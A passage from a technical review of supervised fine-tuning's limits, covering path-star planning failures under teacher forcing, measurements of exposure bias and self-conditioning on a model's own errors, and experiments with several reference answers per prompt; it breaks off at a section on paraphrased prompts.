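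Diffusion language models also fill in missing tokens in a flexible order, but with less reliable results. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), some runs on graphs with five paths succeeded and others never progressed, depending on the random initial parameters. The left-to-right model in the same comparison did no better than guessing.

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, kept teacher forcing and changed the data. In half the examples, they inserted one or more later nodes of the path, between special markers, ahead of the first node. The small example might become 4, [2], 8, 2, 7. The model then has to predict 2 from the goal, which takes one backward lookup, and 8 from 2, which takes another. Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, only guessed after ordinary fine-tuning.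 After training on the changed data, it reached 100% on paths of five nodes, even when it answered without writing a later node first. On two paths of ten nodes, it still guessed when answering directly, but reached 91% when it first wrote some intermediate nodes itself.

A smaller change to the loss can be enough to teach the task. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added outputs that predict tokens further ahead during training, and removed them when generating answers. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training, however much data they used. Predicting one extra token ahead raised it to 100% with 500,000 examples.

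They also prove, for a simplified two-layer transformer and paths of three nodes, why the extra token can matter. In the solution, the first layer picks out the goal at the end of the prompt and the second finds the edge that leads to it. While the second layer is untrained, the ordinary loss pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal, because the next token is the middle node and never the goal. The extra prediction's target is the goal, so it pushes attention toward the goal. This can't fully explain why larger models fail, since Bachmann and Nagarajan expect ordinary training to succeed on paths this short. It does show that the gradient can lead a network away from a solution it is able to represent.

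### How much is copying to blame?

Huang and colleagues also tested a graph that branches at every node, so the previous node never determines the next one and copying doesn't work. Ordinary training then improved with more data, which suggests that copying was part of the problem. But in most settings it still did worse than training with extra predictions, so copying can't be the whole problem.

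The most detailed criticism comes from Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. He first confirmed that the failure persists with up to 100 million fresh examples, even on a graph of nine nodes. He then found several small changes that let transformers learn the task with ordinary next-token prediction:

- **Noise in the prefix.** Masking some of the reference nodes in the input, or replacing them with random ones, forces the model to look further than the previous node.
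- **Nearer targets.** The prompt names a random node on the path instead of its end. If it names 2 instead of 7, finding 8 takes a single backward lookup.
- **Mixed lengths.** The training data contains short paths as well as long ones.

Nearer targets and mixed lengths don't make copying any harder, yet the models learn the task. Frydenlund concludes that learning depends on whether the data contains easier versions of the same computation, from which the model can build up the full trace. He calls the wider claim that next-token prediction can't teach planning "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". His results refute the claim that teacher forcing can't teach this task. But all his methods stopped working as the graphs grew, and they depend on a developer who knows which easy steps are missing.

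He also questions whether the task is about planning. In one experiment, before giving its answer, the model had to list the first node of every path together with the last node of the same path. It could do this by following each path to its end, without choosing between them. The models usually listed the right nodes but failed to pair them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Combining several lookups in one prediction seems to be the hard part.

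In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can learn to combine in this way. They trained models to output only the first node, with paths of a single length in each run, and counted a length as solved if accuracy was detectably above chance for at least one number of paths. They define depth as the number of nodes after the start, so a five-node path has a depth of 4.

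| Model | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, had its written reasoning switched off for this test, and the public can't fine-tune it. The small transformer's limit is consistent with the original result, because the shortest paths that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had a depth of 4. The limits are not exact, however. Thankaraj and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B could solve graphs with two or five paths at that depth after ordinary fine-tuning, whereas the larger Qwen2.5-7B failed at that depth in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

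Scale therefore helps, but slowly, and the obstacle seems to be the training signal more than the networks' capacity. Language models trained on paths of depth 5 or less could solve new paths up to depth 8, while models trained directly on depths 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems handled at least 15 steps.

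### When the response contains its reasoning

Many SFT datasets now contain responses that work through a problem before answering it. For the path-star task, the response could first trace 7, 2, 8, 4 and then give the path from 4 to 7. Each token would then need only one lookup, and the copying that causes failure on the original task would be the right method. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write such a trace solved paths of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. Bachmann and Nagarajan also identify written reasoning as the immediate way to avoid the failure, but doubt that it is available for less structured tasks such as writing stories.

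This remedy depends on references that present the reasoning in the order in which someone could discover it, and polished solutions often don't. A textbook proof that $x^2$ is continuous at 3 may begin, "Let $\delta = \min(1, \varepsilon/7)$." The 7 comes from a later line, which uses the bound $|x + 3| < 7$. Teacher forcing makes the later lines easy, because $\delta$ is already in the prefix, but the model has to produce the 7 before the proof gives a reason for it. A capable model can probably work out this constant without writing out the steps. Harder proofs can begin with choices that take many more steps to find, and a reference that includes the rough work would teach those choices better.

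Letting a model write something before it answers is not enough if the hard step remains. Frydenlund let models list the nodes of the correct path in any order before answering. Listing them backwards from the goal would have made the task trivial, but the models didn't learn to do this unless the references prescribed that order. Thankaraj and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on step-by-step traces of an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph. Even with the steps written out, the model benefited from learning to look ahead. On graphs of 15 nodes, its final answers were correct 27% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 48% when the training data also included some information about later steps.

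Evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed. In three-digit addition, where the leading digit depends on carries from the right, Bachmann and Nagarajan found that hiding the prefix made learning faster than ordinary training, and writing the digits in reverse made it faster still. Huang and colleagues found that training a model to predict seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10% to 87%, compared with ordinary training, on logic puzzles that require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. But on Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the same change raised accuracy only from 60% to 65%.

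Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjecture that teacher forcing leads to contrived stories, because a model learns to explain plot twists after they happen instead of setting them up. The closest test so far doesn't support this. Thankaraj and colleagues trained one model on simple children's stories with later sentences inserted as goals, and another on the plain stories. When neither model was given a goal, GPT-4 rated the stories from the one trained with goals better only 40% of the time. Stories this simple may need little planning, so the conjecture could still hold for longer fiction.

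Ordinary SFT is unlikely to fail as completely as it does on the path-star task, because datasets usually mix easy and hard problems and pretraining has already taught many of the intermediate steps. The danger is greatest when references give a difficult conclusion before the reasons, since the reasons then come too late to help the model reach it. The model may learn to guess a conclusion and justify it fluently, much as the path-star models followed whichever path they were put on.

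## Measuring how trained models react to their own errors

On the path-star task, models fail even when every earlier token in the prefix is correct, so measuring exposure bias takes a different experiment. Researchers keep the model fixed, have it continue from reference text, its own output, or text with planted errors, and compare the continuations. If the model does worse after its own output than after reference text, the mismatch between training and generation hurts its performance. If the difference grows with the length of the prefix, errors are compounding. Planted errors let researchers control the number of mistakes in the prefix, but they may not resemble the mistakes the model would make by itself.

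### Open-ended text

Early results suggested that exposure bias did little harm. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 60 words of either real text or the model's own output, and had it write 20 more. Scores such as BLEU were at most about 1% better after real text. Human raters, using a scale from 0 to 5, saw a difference of 0.02 to 0.04 points in quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points in how well the new words fitted the text before them. None of these differences clearly grew with the length of the prefix.

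BLEU has a weakness here, because a continuation can score well without having anything to do with its prefix. He and colleagues therefore also compared the model's probabilities for the next word with those of the source. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind Wikipedia, so they used a trained 16-layer model as the source and trained a 4-layer model on its output. Their measure is a ratio:

$$\text{EB-C} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\theta}\left[d\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s),\, q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[d\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s),\, q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]}$$

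Here $s$ is a prefix, $q$ is the source and $d$ is a distance between two distributions. The prefixes come from the model in the numerator and from the source in the denominator, so a ratio of 1 means the model predicts equally well after both. The ratios were between 1.00 and 1.03, with no upward trend. When the prefix was source text with its words shuffled, the ratio was about 1.88.

Replacing 30% of the words in a real prefix with random ones lowered BLEU by about 10%, but the damage faded when the model generated more text before the measurement began. He and colleagues called this self-recovery, and the published version of the paper is titled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021).

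They also argue that maximum likelihood training makes severe exposure bias unlikely. Suppose a source produces two-letter strings, half beginning with A and half with B. A model begins with A 90% of the time, and its error on the second letter is 0.4 after A and zero after B. Its average error is 0.2 on the source's prefixes and 0.36 on its own, a ratio of 1.8. They say training is unlikely to produce such a model, because good predictions after B suggest that the data contained more strings beginning with B, and the model would then begin with B more often. The argument works for prefixes that occur in the data, but it is weaker for long texts, where a model can reach prefixes that the data doesn't contain.

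Arora and colleagues found much larger effects. They tested the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the source. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens up to a length of 512. They then calculated the excess error defined earlier, which is 0% if errors don't accumulate. The result depended heavily on how they chose each token:

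| Method of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities | 25% | 0.16 |

Beam search here keeps five partial continuations and selects the one with the highest overall probability. Human text scores 0.03 on the repetition measure.

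Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as near-quadratic. The curve bends upwards but stays far from the worst case. Fully quadratic growth over 500 tokens would make the total 500 times as large as without accumulation, but with ordinary sampling it was 1.39 times as large. The decoding method, as well as teacher forcing, contributes to the higher figures in the first two rows. Always taking the most probable token doesn't reproduce the model's distribution, so even a perfect model would soon reach prefixes that the source rarely produces.

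They also found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't reveal this accumulation of errors. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss per token on reference text. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on reference prefixes, but only 0.40 with the average error per token on the model's own prefixes. This makes sense because perplexity is calculated without any tokens that the model wrote. However, the correlations come from different lengths of text by one model, so they don't show that a model with lower perplexity accumulates as much error as one with higher perplexity.

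### Why the two results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the lengths tested. If the excess error in ordinary sampling rises linearly to 39% at 500 tokens, it is only about 5% at 60 tokens, the longest length in He and colleagues' main tests. They got similar results with prefixes of 80 and 100 words, but did not test prefixes of several hundred words.

The choice of distance also matters. The distances that He and colleagues used have an upper limit, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the other study has none. Suppose the source splits its probability equally between two tokens. One model gives the first token a probability of 0.01, another gives it 0.0001, and both give the rest to the second token. The second model is 2% worse by the total variation distance, one of the two that He and colleagues used (0.4999 against 0.49), but 142% worse by the Kullback–Leibler divergence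 (3.91 against 1.61). A few tokens to which the model gives almost no probability can therefore dominate the Kullback–Leibler divergence while barely affecting the total variation distance.

The two studies also used different kinds of sources for comparison. He and colleagues trained their small model on output from the same source they compared it with. GPT-2 had been trained on general web pages, while the model standing in for its source had been trained further on Wikipedia. The results are compatible if a model's own text does little harm over a few dozen tokens but then sometimes leads it into loops that produce very large errors. Neither study isolates the effect of SFT, because both main models were trained on ordinary text rather than on prompts and responses.

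A model can score low on these measures and still generate poor text. He and colleagues point out that a model that completely ignores its prefix has no exposure bias and so passes their test.

### Measuring the gap against a teacher

Distillation offers a cleaner version of this measurement, because the source is a teacher model whose probabilities researchers can compute on any prefix. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, applied it to small models that answer questions about images. Let $P_T$ be the teacher and $P_S$ the student. They add up the divergence between the two over the first $l$ tokens, once on prefixes from the dataset and once on prefixes that the student has written:

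$$E_{\text{train}}(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

$$E_{\text{test}}(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; \hat{y}_{<t} \sim P_S}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, P_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The train-test gap is $E_{\text{test}}(l) - E_{\text{train}}(l)$. If divergence averages 0.10 per token on the dataset's prefixes and 0.13 on the student's own, the gap after 100 tokens is 13 − 10 = 3. On 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens, the gap for a student trained by ordinary distillation grew with response length.

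Chen and colleagues also report the excess error as a percentage, but their baseline uses prefixes written by the teacher instead of prefixes from the dataset. The excess error was about 30% for ordinary distillation and between 0 and 10% for their method, which includes tokens sampled from the student during training. *DistillLens* (2026) uses the same percentage to compare distillation methods, so the measure Arora and colleagues introduced for GPT-2 is still in use.

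The percentage is negative when the student agrees with the teacher more closely on its own text than on the teacher's. Chen and colleagues read a negative value as a sign that some exposure bias remains, since the student still behaves differently on the two kinds of prefix. A more basic problem is that these formulas measure agreement with the teacher, not correctness. If the student writes that 15 is prime and both models build on the mistake, the divergence is close to zero.

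### Translation outside the training domain

The harm a bad prefix does may depend on how familiar the prompt is. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained transformers to translate medical texts from German into English, then tested them on medical texts and on four other kinds, including legal documents and film subtitles. Two bilingual annotators found hallucinations, translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the original, in 1–2% of the medical translations and 33–35% of the others. One model translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a phrase typical of a medicine leaflet.

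To see why a model continues such a sentence, Wang and Sennrich computed the probabilities it gave, token by token, to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the correct translation had clearly higher probabilities only at the first few tokens. After that, given the preceding tokens of each sentence, the model gave the next token about the same probability in both. Once the model has begun a hallucination, the later tokens therefore do little to make it less probable than a faithful translation. On medical texts, the later probabilities followed a similar pattern, but the correct opening had a much larger advantage, so the model seldom began a hallucination.

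This also explains why one model hallucinated more when beam search considered more candidate translations, even though that ought to help. Its hallucination rate rose from 27% with one candidate to 39% with 50. A wider search keeps more of the unlikely openings, and some of them lead to hallucinations whose later words have a high probability.

Training the models further on their own sampled translations, with BLEU as the reward, reduced hallucinations from 33% to 26% in one model and from 35% to 29% in another. Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias partly caused the hallucinations. The reduction is limited evidence for this because the extra training also changed the loss, which now scored whole translations, including bad ones. About four fifths of the hallucinations also remained. Wang and Sennrich's token-by-token comparison is more direct evidence that the models relied too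 much on the text they had already produced and too little on the German original.

### A running sum with a controlled history

In free text and translation, it is hard to say exactly when a model has made an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which every step has one right answer and is easy by itself. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model replies with the sum of all the values so far. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

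Sinha and colleagues used two measures. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is correct given the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if a model replies 58 instead of 57 and must then subtract 64, a reply of −6 counts as correct because 58 − 64 = −6. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

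The experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant turn accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. In separate tests, the models made almost no errors over many turns when they only had to look up values or add two numbers, without keeping a running total. When they kept a running total of numbers the user gave them, accuracy declined, though more slowly than in the full task.

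Turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. Either the conversation's length or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To tell the two apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length was the same in every condition, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

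Both explanations were right. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no mistakes, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning and compare it to exposure bias, but at the level of whole replies instead of single tokens.

Larger models overcame the effect of length but not of errors. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but all got worse as it contained more. Asking models to check their previous total before each reply gave mixed results. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only because each new total in this task depends on just the last total and the new word.

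The experiment is convincing about this task, but less so about how much self-conditioning matters elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They concede that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of opinion.

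### Carrying an error and making new ones

A follow-up from October 2026 shows why it helps to score different abilities separately. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per turn, again without written reasoning. For each record the model had to do three things:

- recognise whether the record's code had already appeared, up to 300 steps earlier;
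- process the record itself, chiefly by adding two numbers;
- write a counter that goes up by one at every step.

The model's own replies, right or wrong, stayed in the conversation. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and processing errors showed no clear rise. A single score for each reply would have shown a general decline, although only duplicate recognition had clearly got worse.

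That decline also doesn't look like self-conditioning, because the model recognised codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier about as well late in the run as at the start. The additional errors came from codes that had appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run, and from new codes that the model mistook for old ones, perhaps because it had more codes to keep apart.

The counter was reliable but fragile. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, with no clear effect on how the model processed the records. In another experiment, he set the counter in one of the model's replies 10 too high. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps.

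A model that counts 111, 112, 113 after a planted 110 makes no further mistakes as measured by turn accuracy. The original error persists without causing new ones, whereas in the running-sum task, a history full of errors did cause new ones. Compounding in the classical analysis of behaviour cloning covers both cases, because it counts a loss at every step after the first mistake, but the two cases need different remedies. An occasional reminder of the correct state might be enough for a persistent error, but it wouldn't stop a model from making new ones.

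### Models that reason before answering

Qwen3 models can also write out their reasoning before each reply. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning with this mode on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier reply in the history was wrong.

They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. The second reason seems to fit better, because the same models showed self-conditioning with the reasoning mode off. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step didn't remove the effect, but their context still contained their earlier reasoning, including planted errors.

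If so, the reasoning models succeeded by ignoring the faulty history, which is not always possible. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with a wrong solution, and told them to check it before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, which were among the 11. Most models were therefore reacting to another model's errors, so this is mainly a test of how models handle errors in the prompt and not of exposure bias in the strict sense. Results on problems from two mathematics competitions varied widely between models:

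| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | AIME 2024, one wrong draft | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |

Telling the models explicitly that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, their new attempts were structurally closer to the wrong draft than their independent attempts were. GPT-OSS-20B also got gradually worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers, while taking a majority vote among independent answers improved its results. The strongest models lost little, and newer ones may lose even less.

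A model's accuracy on a problem may be a poor predictor of its accuracy after earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured accuracy on each problem with and without wrong answers in the model's earlier turns. On one set of spatial puzzles, with two wrong answers in the history, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For the much smaller Gemma2 9B, tested on science questions, the correlation fell from 0.30 with two wrong answers to about zero with ten.

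Errors inside a chain of reasoning are often less harmful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupted one step of a model's reasoning on problems it had solved, then let it continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without correcting it in 45%. In the other 28%, the error led to a wrong answer. These results resemble the self-recovery that He and colleagues saw earlier in Wikipedia text. The high share of errors with no effect also suggests that many written steps aren't needed for the answer, which makes a chain of reasoning more robust than the power law for independent errors implies.

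### A fault of training or a correct prediction?

These experiments can't show which part of a model's training causes its behaviour, because they vary the prefix but not the training. Qwen3, GPT-OSS and the other recent models went through pretraining and several later stages, of which SFT was only one. Those later stages can affect how a model reacts to its own earlier output. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn and measured how it shifted the answer to a different question. A fixed shift along one direction inside the network pushed the second answer the opposite way for at most 21% of questions in three base models, but for 14–49% in the versions trained to follow instructions. In one further instruction-tuned model, the figure was 96%. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of other training on instructions.

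Making more errors after errors may also be exactly what a good predictor of text should do. Suppose 95% of the writers in a corpus are careful and get 1% of sums wrong, and the other 5% are careless and get half of them wrong. A reader who has seen ten answers from an unknown writer can use Bayes' rule to predict the next one:

| Wrong answers among the ten | Chance that the writer is careless | Chance that the next answer is wrong |
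|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 19% |
| 3 | 98% | 49% |

A language model that had learned this corpus perfectly would make the same predictions, so it would show strong self-conditioning when errors were planted in its history. Yet it would have no exposure bias, because by the chain rule it would produce careless transcripts exactly as often as the corpus contains them. Sinha and colleagues link self-conditioning to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at this, which would explain why scale doesn't help. Cheng and colleagues likewise attribute their results to a reliance on context that models acquire in pretraining.

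Still, this habit can turn a small imperfection into a larger one. If the model imitates careful writers with an error rate of 3% instead of 1%, the chance of two or more mistakes in its first ten answers rises from 0.4% to more than 3%. After two mistakes, the model begins to predict the answers of a careless writer, because its own mistakes are now evidence about who is writing. SFT on flawless references could lower the initial error rate, but those references contain no examples of a writer who makes two mistakes and then returns to being careful, so what the model does in that situation depends on what it learned elsewhere.

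## Training experiments with several reference answers per prompt

Unlike tests on finished models, training experiments can isolate the effects of SFT, because researchers change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. The most direct way to study the limitation of a single reference is to add more references. In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on between 1 and 16 responses per prompt. The modes in the title are the different kinds of good answer to a prompt. If the data has only one response per prompt, chance decides which kind it contains.

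### More prompts or more responses?

Suppose the training data has $N$ random prompts with $K$ random responses each. For a fixed model, the average log-loss on this data estimates the model's expected log-loss, and the estimate varies from sample to sample. Some of this variation arises because some prompts have responses that are harder to predict. Let $V_p$ be the variance, across prompts, of the expected loss for each prompt. The rest arises because responses to the same prompt differ. Let $V_r$ be the variance of the loss among responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts.

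Averaging over $K$ responses divides $V_r$ by $K$ but leaves $V_p$ as it is, because all $K$ responses share a prompt. The average loss on one prompt therefore has variance $V_p + V_r/K$. The prompts are independent, so averaging over $N$ of them divides this by $N$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_p}{N} + \frac{V_r}{NK}$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding responses per prompt shrinks only the last. On Gold, a dataset of instructions with 64 candidate responses each, Amin and colleagues estimate $V_r/V_p$ at 0.751. Even an unlimited number of responses per prompt would therefore remove only 43% of the variance (0.751/1.751), while doubling the number of prompts would remove 50%.

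Responses are usually cheaper than prompts, though, because a model can generate them. If a prompt costs $C_p$ and a response $C_r$, a budget $B$ pays for $N = B/(C_p + KC_r)$ prompts. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\left(V_pC_p + V_rC_r + V_pC_rK + \frac{V_rC_p}{K}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on $K$. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, $V_pC_r - V_rC_p/K^2$, is zero, so the best number of responses is

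$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_r}{V_p}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

With the ratio of 0.751 and prompts that cost ten times as much as responses, this is $\sqrt{7.51}$, or about 2.7. The table is for a budget that would buy 1,000 prompts with one response each.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Variance, relative to one response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 917 | 86% |
| 3 | 846 | 84% |
| 4 | 786 | 86% |
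| 8 | 611 | 102% |
| 16 | 423 | 141% |

Most of the benefit comes with the second response. Eight responses are slightly worse than one, because they leave money for only 611 prompts.

The paper's main text misprints the condition for preferring several responses as $V_r/V_p > C_r/C_r$. The right side is always 1, so Gold would fail the test whatever the costs. The proof in the appendix correctly has $C_r/C_p$ on the right side, which is 0.1 in this example. This is the condition for $K^*$ to exceed 1. Because the number of responses must be whole, the appendix also gives the condition for two responses to beat one. Gold easily meets this condition, which requires $V_r/V_p$ to exceed $2C_r/C_p$, or 0.2 here.

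Amin and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation in which small networks learned a function with three equally valid answers to every input. The formula gave an optimum of about 5.3 responses per input, and the loss on new data was lowest at 6 to 8. Real fine-tuning may follow the formula less closely, because the formula describes how precisely the data measures the loss of one fixed model, whereas training involves choosing between models. A prompt that is equally hard for every model adds to $V_p$ without making that choice harder, and a response that is equally odd to every model does the same to $V_r$, so their ratio could be too high or too low.

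### Results with language models

For the main experiment, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 800 prompts from Gold. They picked the responses for each prompt at random from the 64 candidates. Every model's loss on held-out references fell by 0.07 to 0.16 as the number of responses per prompt rose from 1 to 16.

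For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt was 1.556, 1.515, 1.488, 1.462 and 1.441. Successive doublings therefore lowered the loss by 0.041, 0.027, 0.026 and 0.021. If these reductions followed the term $V_r/(NK)$ alone, each would be about half the one before. They shrink more slowly, so the variance law can't fully explain them.

Memorisation may account for some of the difference. All runs had the same number of training steps, so the model trained on one response per prompt saw each response 16 times as often as the model trained on 16. Amin and colleagues call this design conservative because it gives the larger datasets fewer passes. But many passes over the same 800 responses can make a model overconfident about them, which raises its loss on new ones.

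They then compared one random response with two on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | $V_r/V_p$ | Loss, one response | Loss, two responses | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.102 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.751 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.136 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.122 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

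The datasets with high ratios gained most, as predicted, although the last two are in the wrong order and four datasets is a small sample. These runs don't test the budget formula, because the number of prompts stayed the same and the additional responses cost nothing. At a cost ratio of ten to one, UltraFeedback and Nectar are below the threshold of 0.2, so a developer on a fixed budget would do better to buy new prompts for them rather than more responses.

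### Lower loss without better answers

Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts the references in a dataset, so it is a poor guide to answer quality when the references are poor. The references in Gold came from small, weak models. As the loss of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 1.556 to 1.441, its answers apparently got worse. Amin and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and scored them with a reward model. The average score of the best answer fell from 10.63 to 8.30, probably because the model had learned to write more like the weak models. They treat the reward as a diagnostic and not as the goal, which is consistent with their aim of matching the distribution of responses, but a developer who wants good answers would judge the run differently.

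On CodeContests, where running the programs shows whether they are correct, the large drop in loss did not clearly improve results. With 1, 2 and 4 random responses per prompt, the loss was 0.792, 0.712 and 0.699, while pass@16 was 14%, 17% and 13%. The test set has 100 problems, so the pass@16 results differ by at most four problems, which could easily be chance. The success rate of single samples hardly changed, from 4.19% with one response to 4.13% with two.

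### Which responses to keep

Developers who generate many candidates per prompt often keep only those that a reward model scores highest, which narrows the range of answers even when all the candidates are good. Suppose half of the correct programs for a task use a loop and half use recursion, and the reward model's scores for each kind are normally distributed, with loops scoring one standard deviation higher on average. Loops then make up 87% of the programs that score at least two standard deviations above the average for recursion, 94% at three standard deviations and 98% at four. Generating more candidates raises the score needed to be among the best, so a larger pool makes the selection more one-sided. Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where one kind of answer dominates the highest scores.

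Random selection keeps the proportions of the pool on average, but a small sample may miss a kind of answer. Diverse selection tries to avoid this with a greedy algorithm that adds one response at a time, choosing each so that every candidate in the pool is as similar as possible to some selected response. If similarity reflects the real kinds of answer, the algorithm covers all of them before it picks a second response of any kind. But it can distort the proportions. Even if 90% of the programs in the pool use loops, a diverse pair contains one that uses loops and one that doesn't. A fourth method weighs diversity against the reward model's score.

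The results for Llama-3.1-8B on Gold show the trade-off. Diversity here is the average difference in meaning between sampled answers, measured by a separate language model.

| Selection | Responses kept | Held-out loss | Reward, best of 16 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.556 | 10.63 | 0.301 |
| Highest-scoring | 1 | 1.602 | 13.04 | 0.259 |
| Random | 16 | 1.441 | 8.30 | 0.287 |
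| Highest-scoring | 16 | 1.483 | 11.15 | 0.240 |
| Diverse | 16 | 1.446 | 8.43 | 0.333 |
| Diverse and high-scoring | 16 | 1.449 | 9.28 | 0.286 |

Keeping the highest-scoring responses reduced diversity and gave the worst fit to the references, but it also produced the best rewards by a wide margin. Training on the single best response earned a higher reward than training on the best 16. The same reward model was used to select the training data and score the results, but a different one ranked the runs in nearly the same order. For the modest aim of producing one good answer, which Joshi and colleagues defend, a single well-chosen reference worked better in these experiments than 16 random ones. With random selection, diversity fell slightly as references were added, from 0.301 to 0.287.

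### Paraphrased prompts

Large datasets often contain the same request in several wordings, each with its own response. Amin and colleagues argue that such repetition can replace additional responses to one prompt. To test this, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write a dataset of 1,000 tasks, each with four versions of the prompt and four answers to every version. They then trained on different parts of it:

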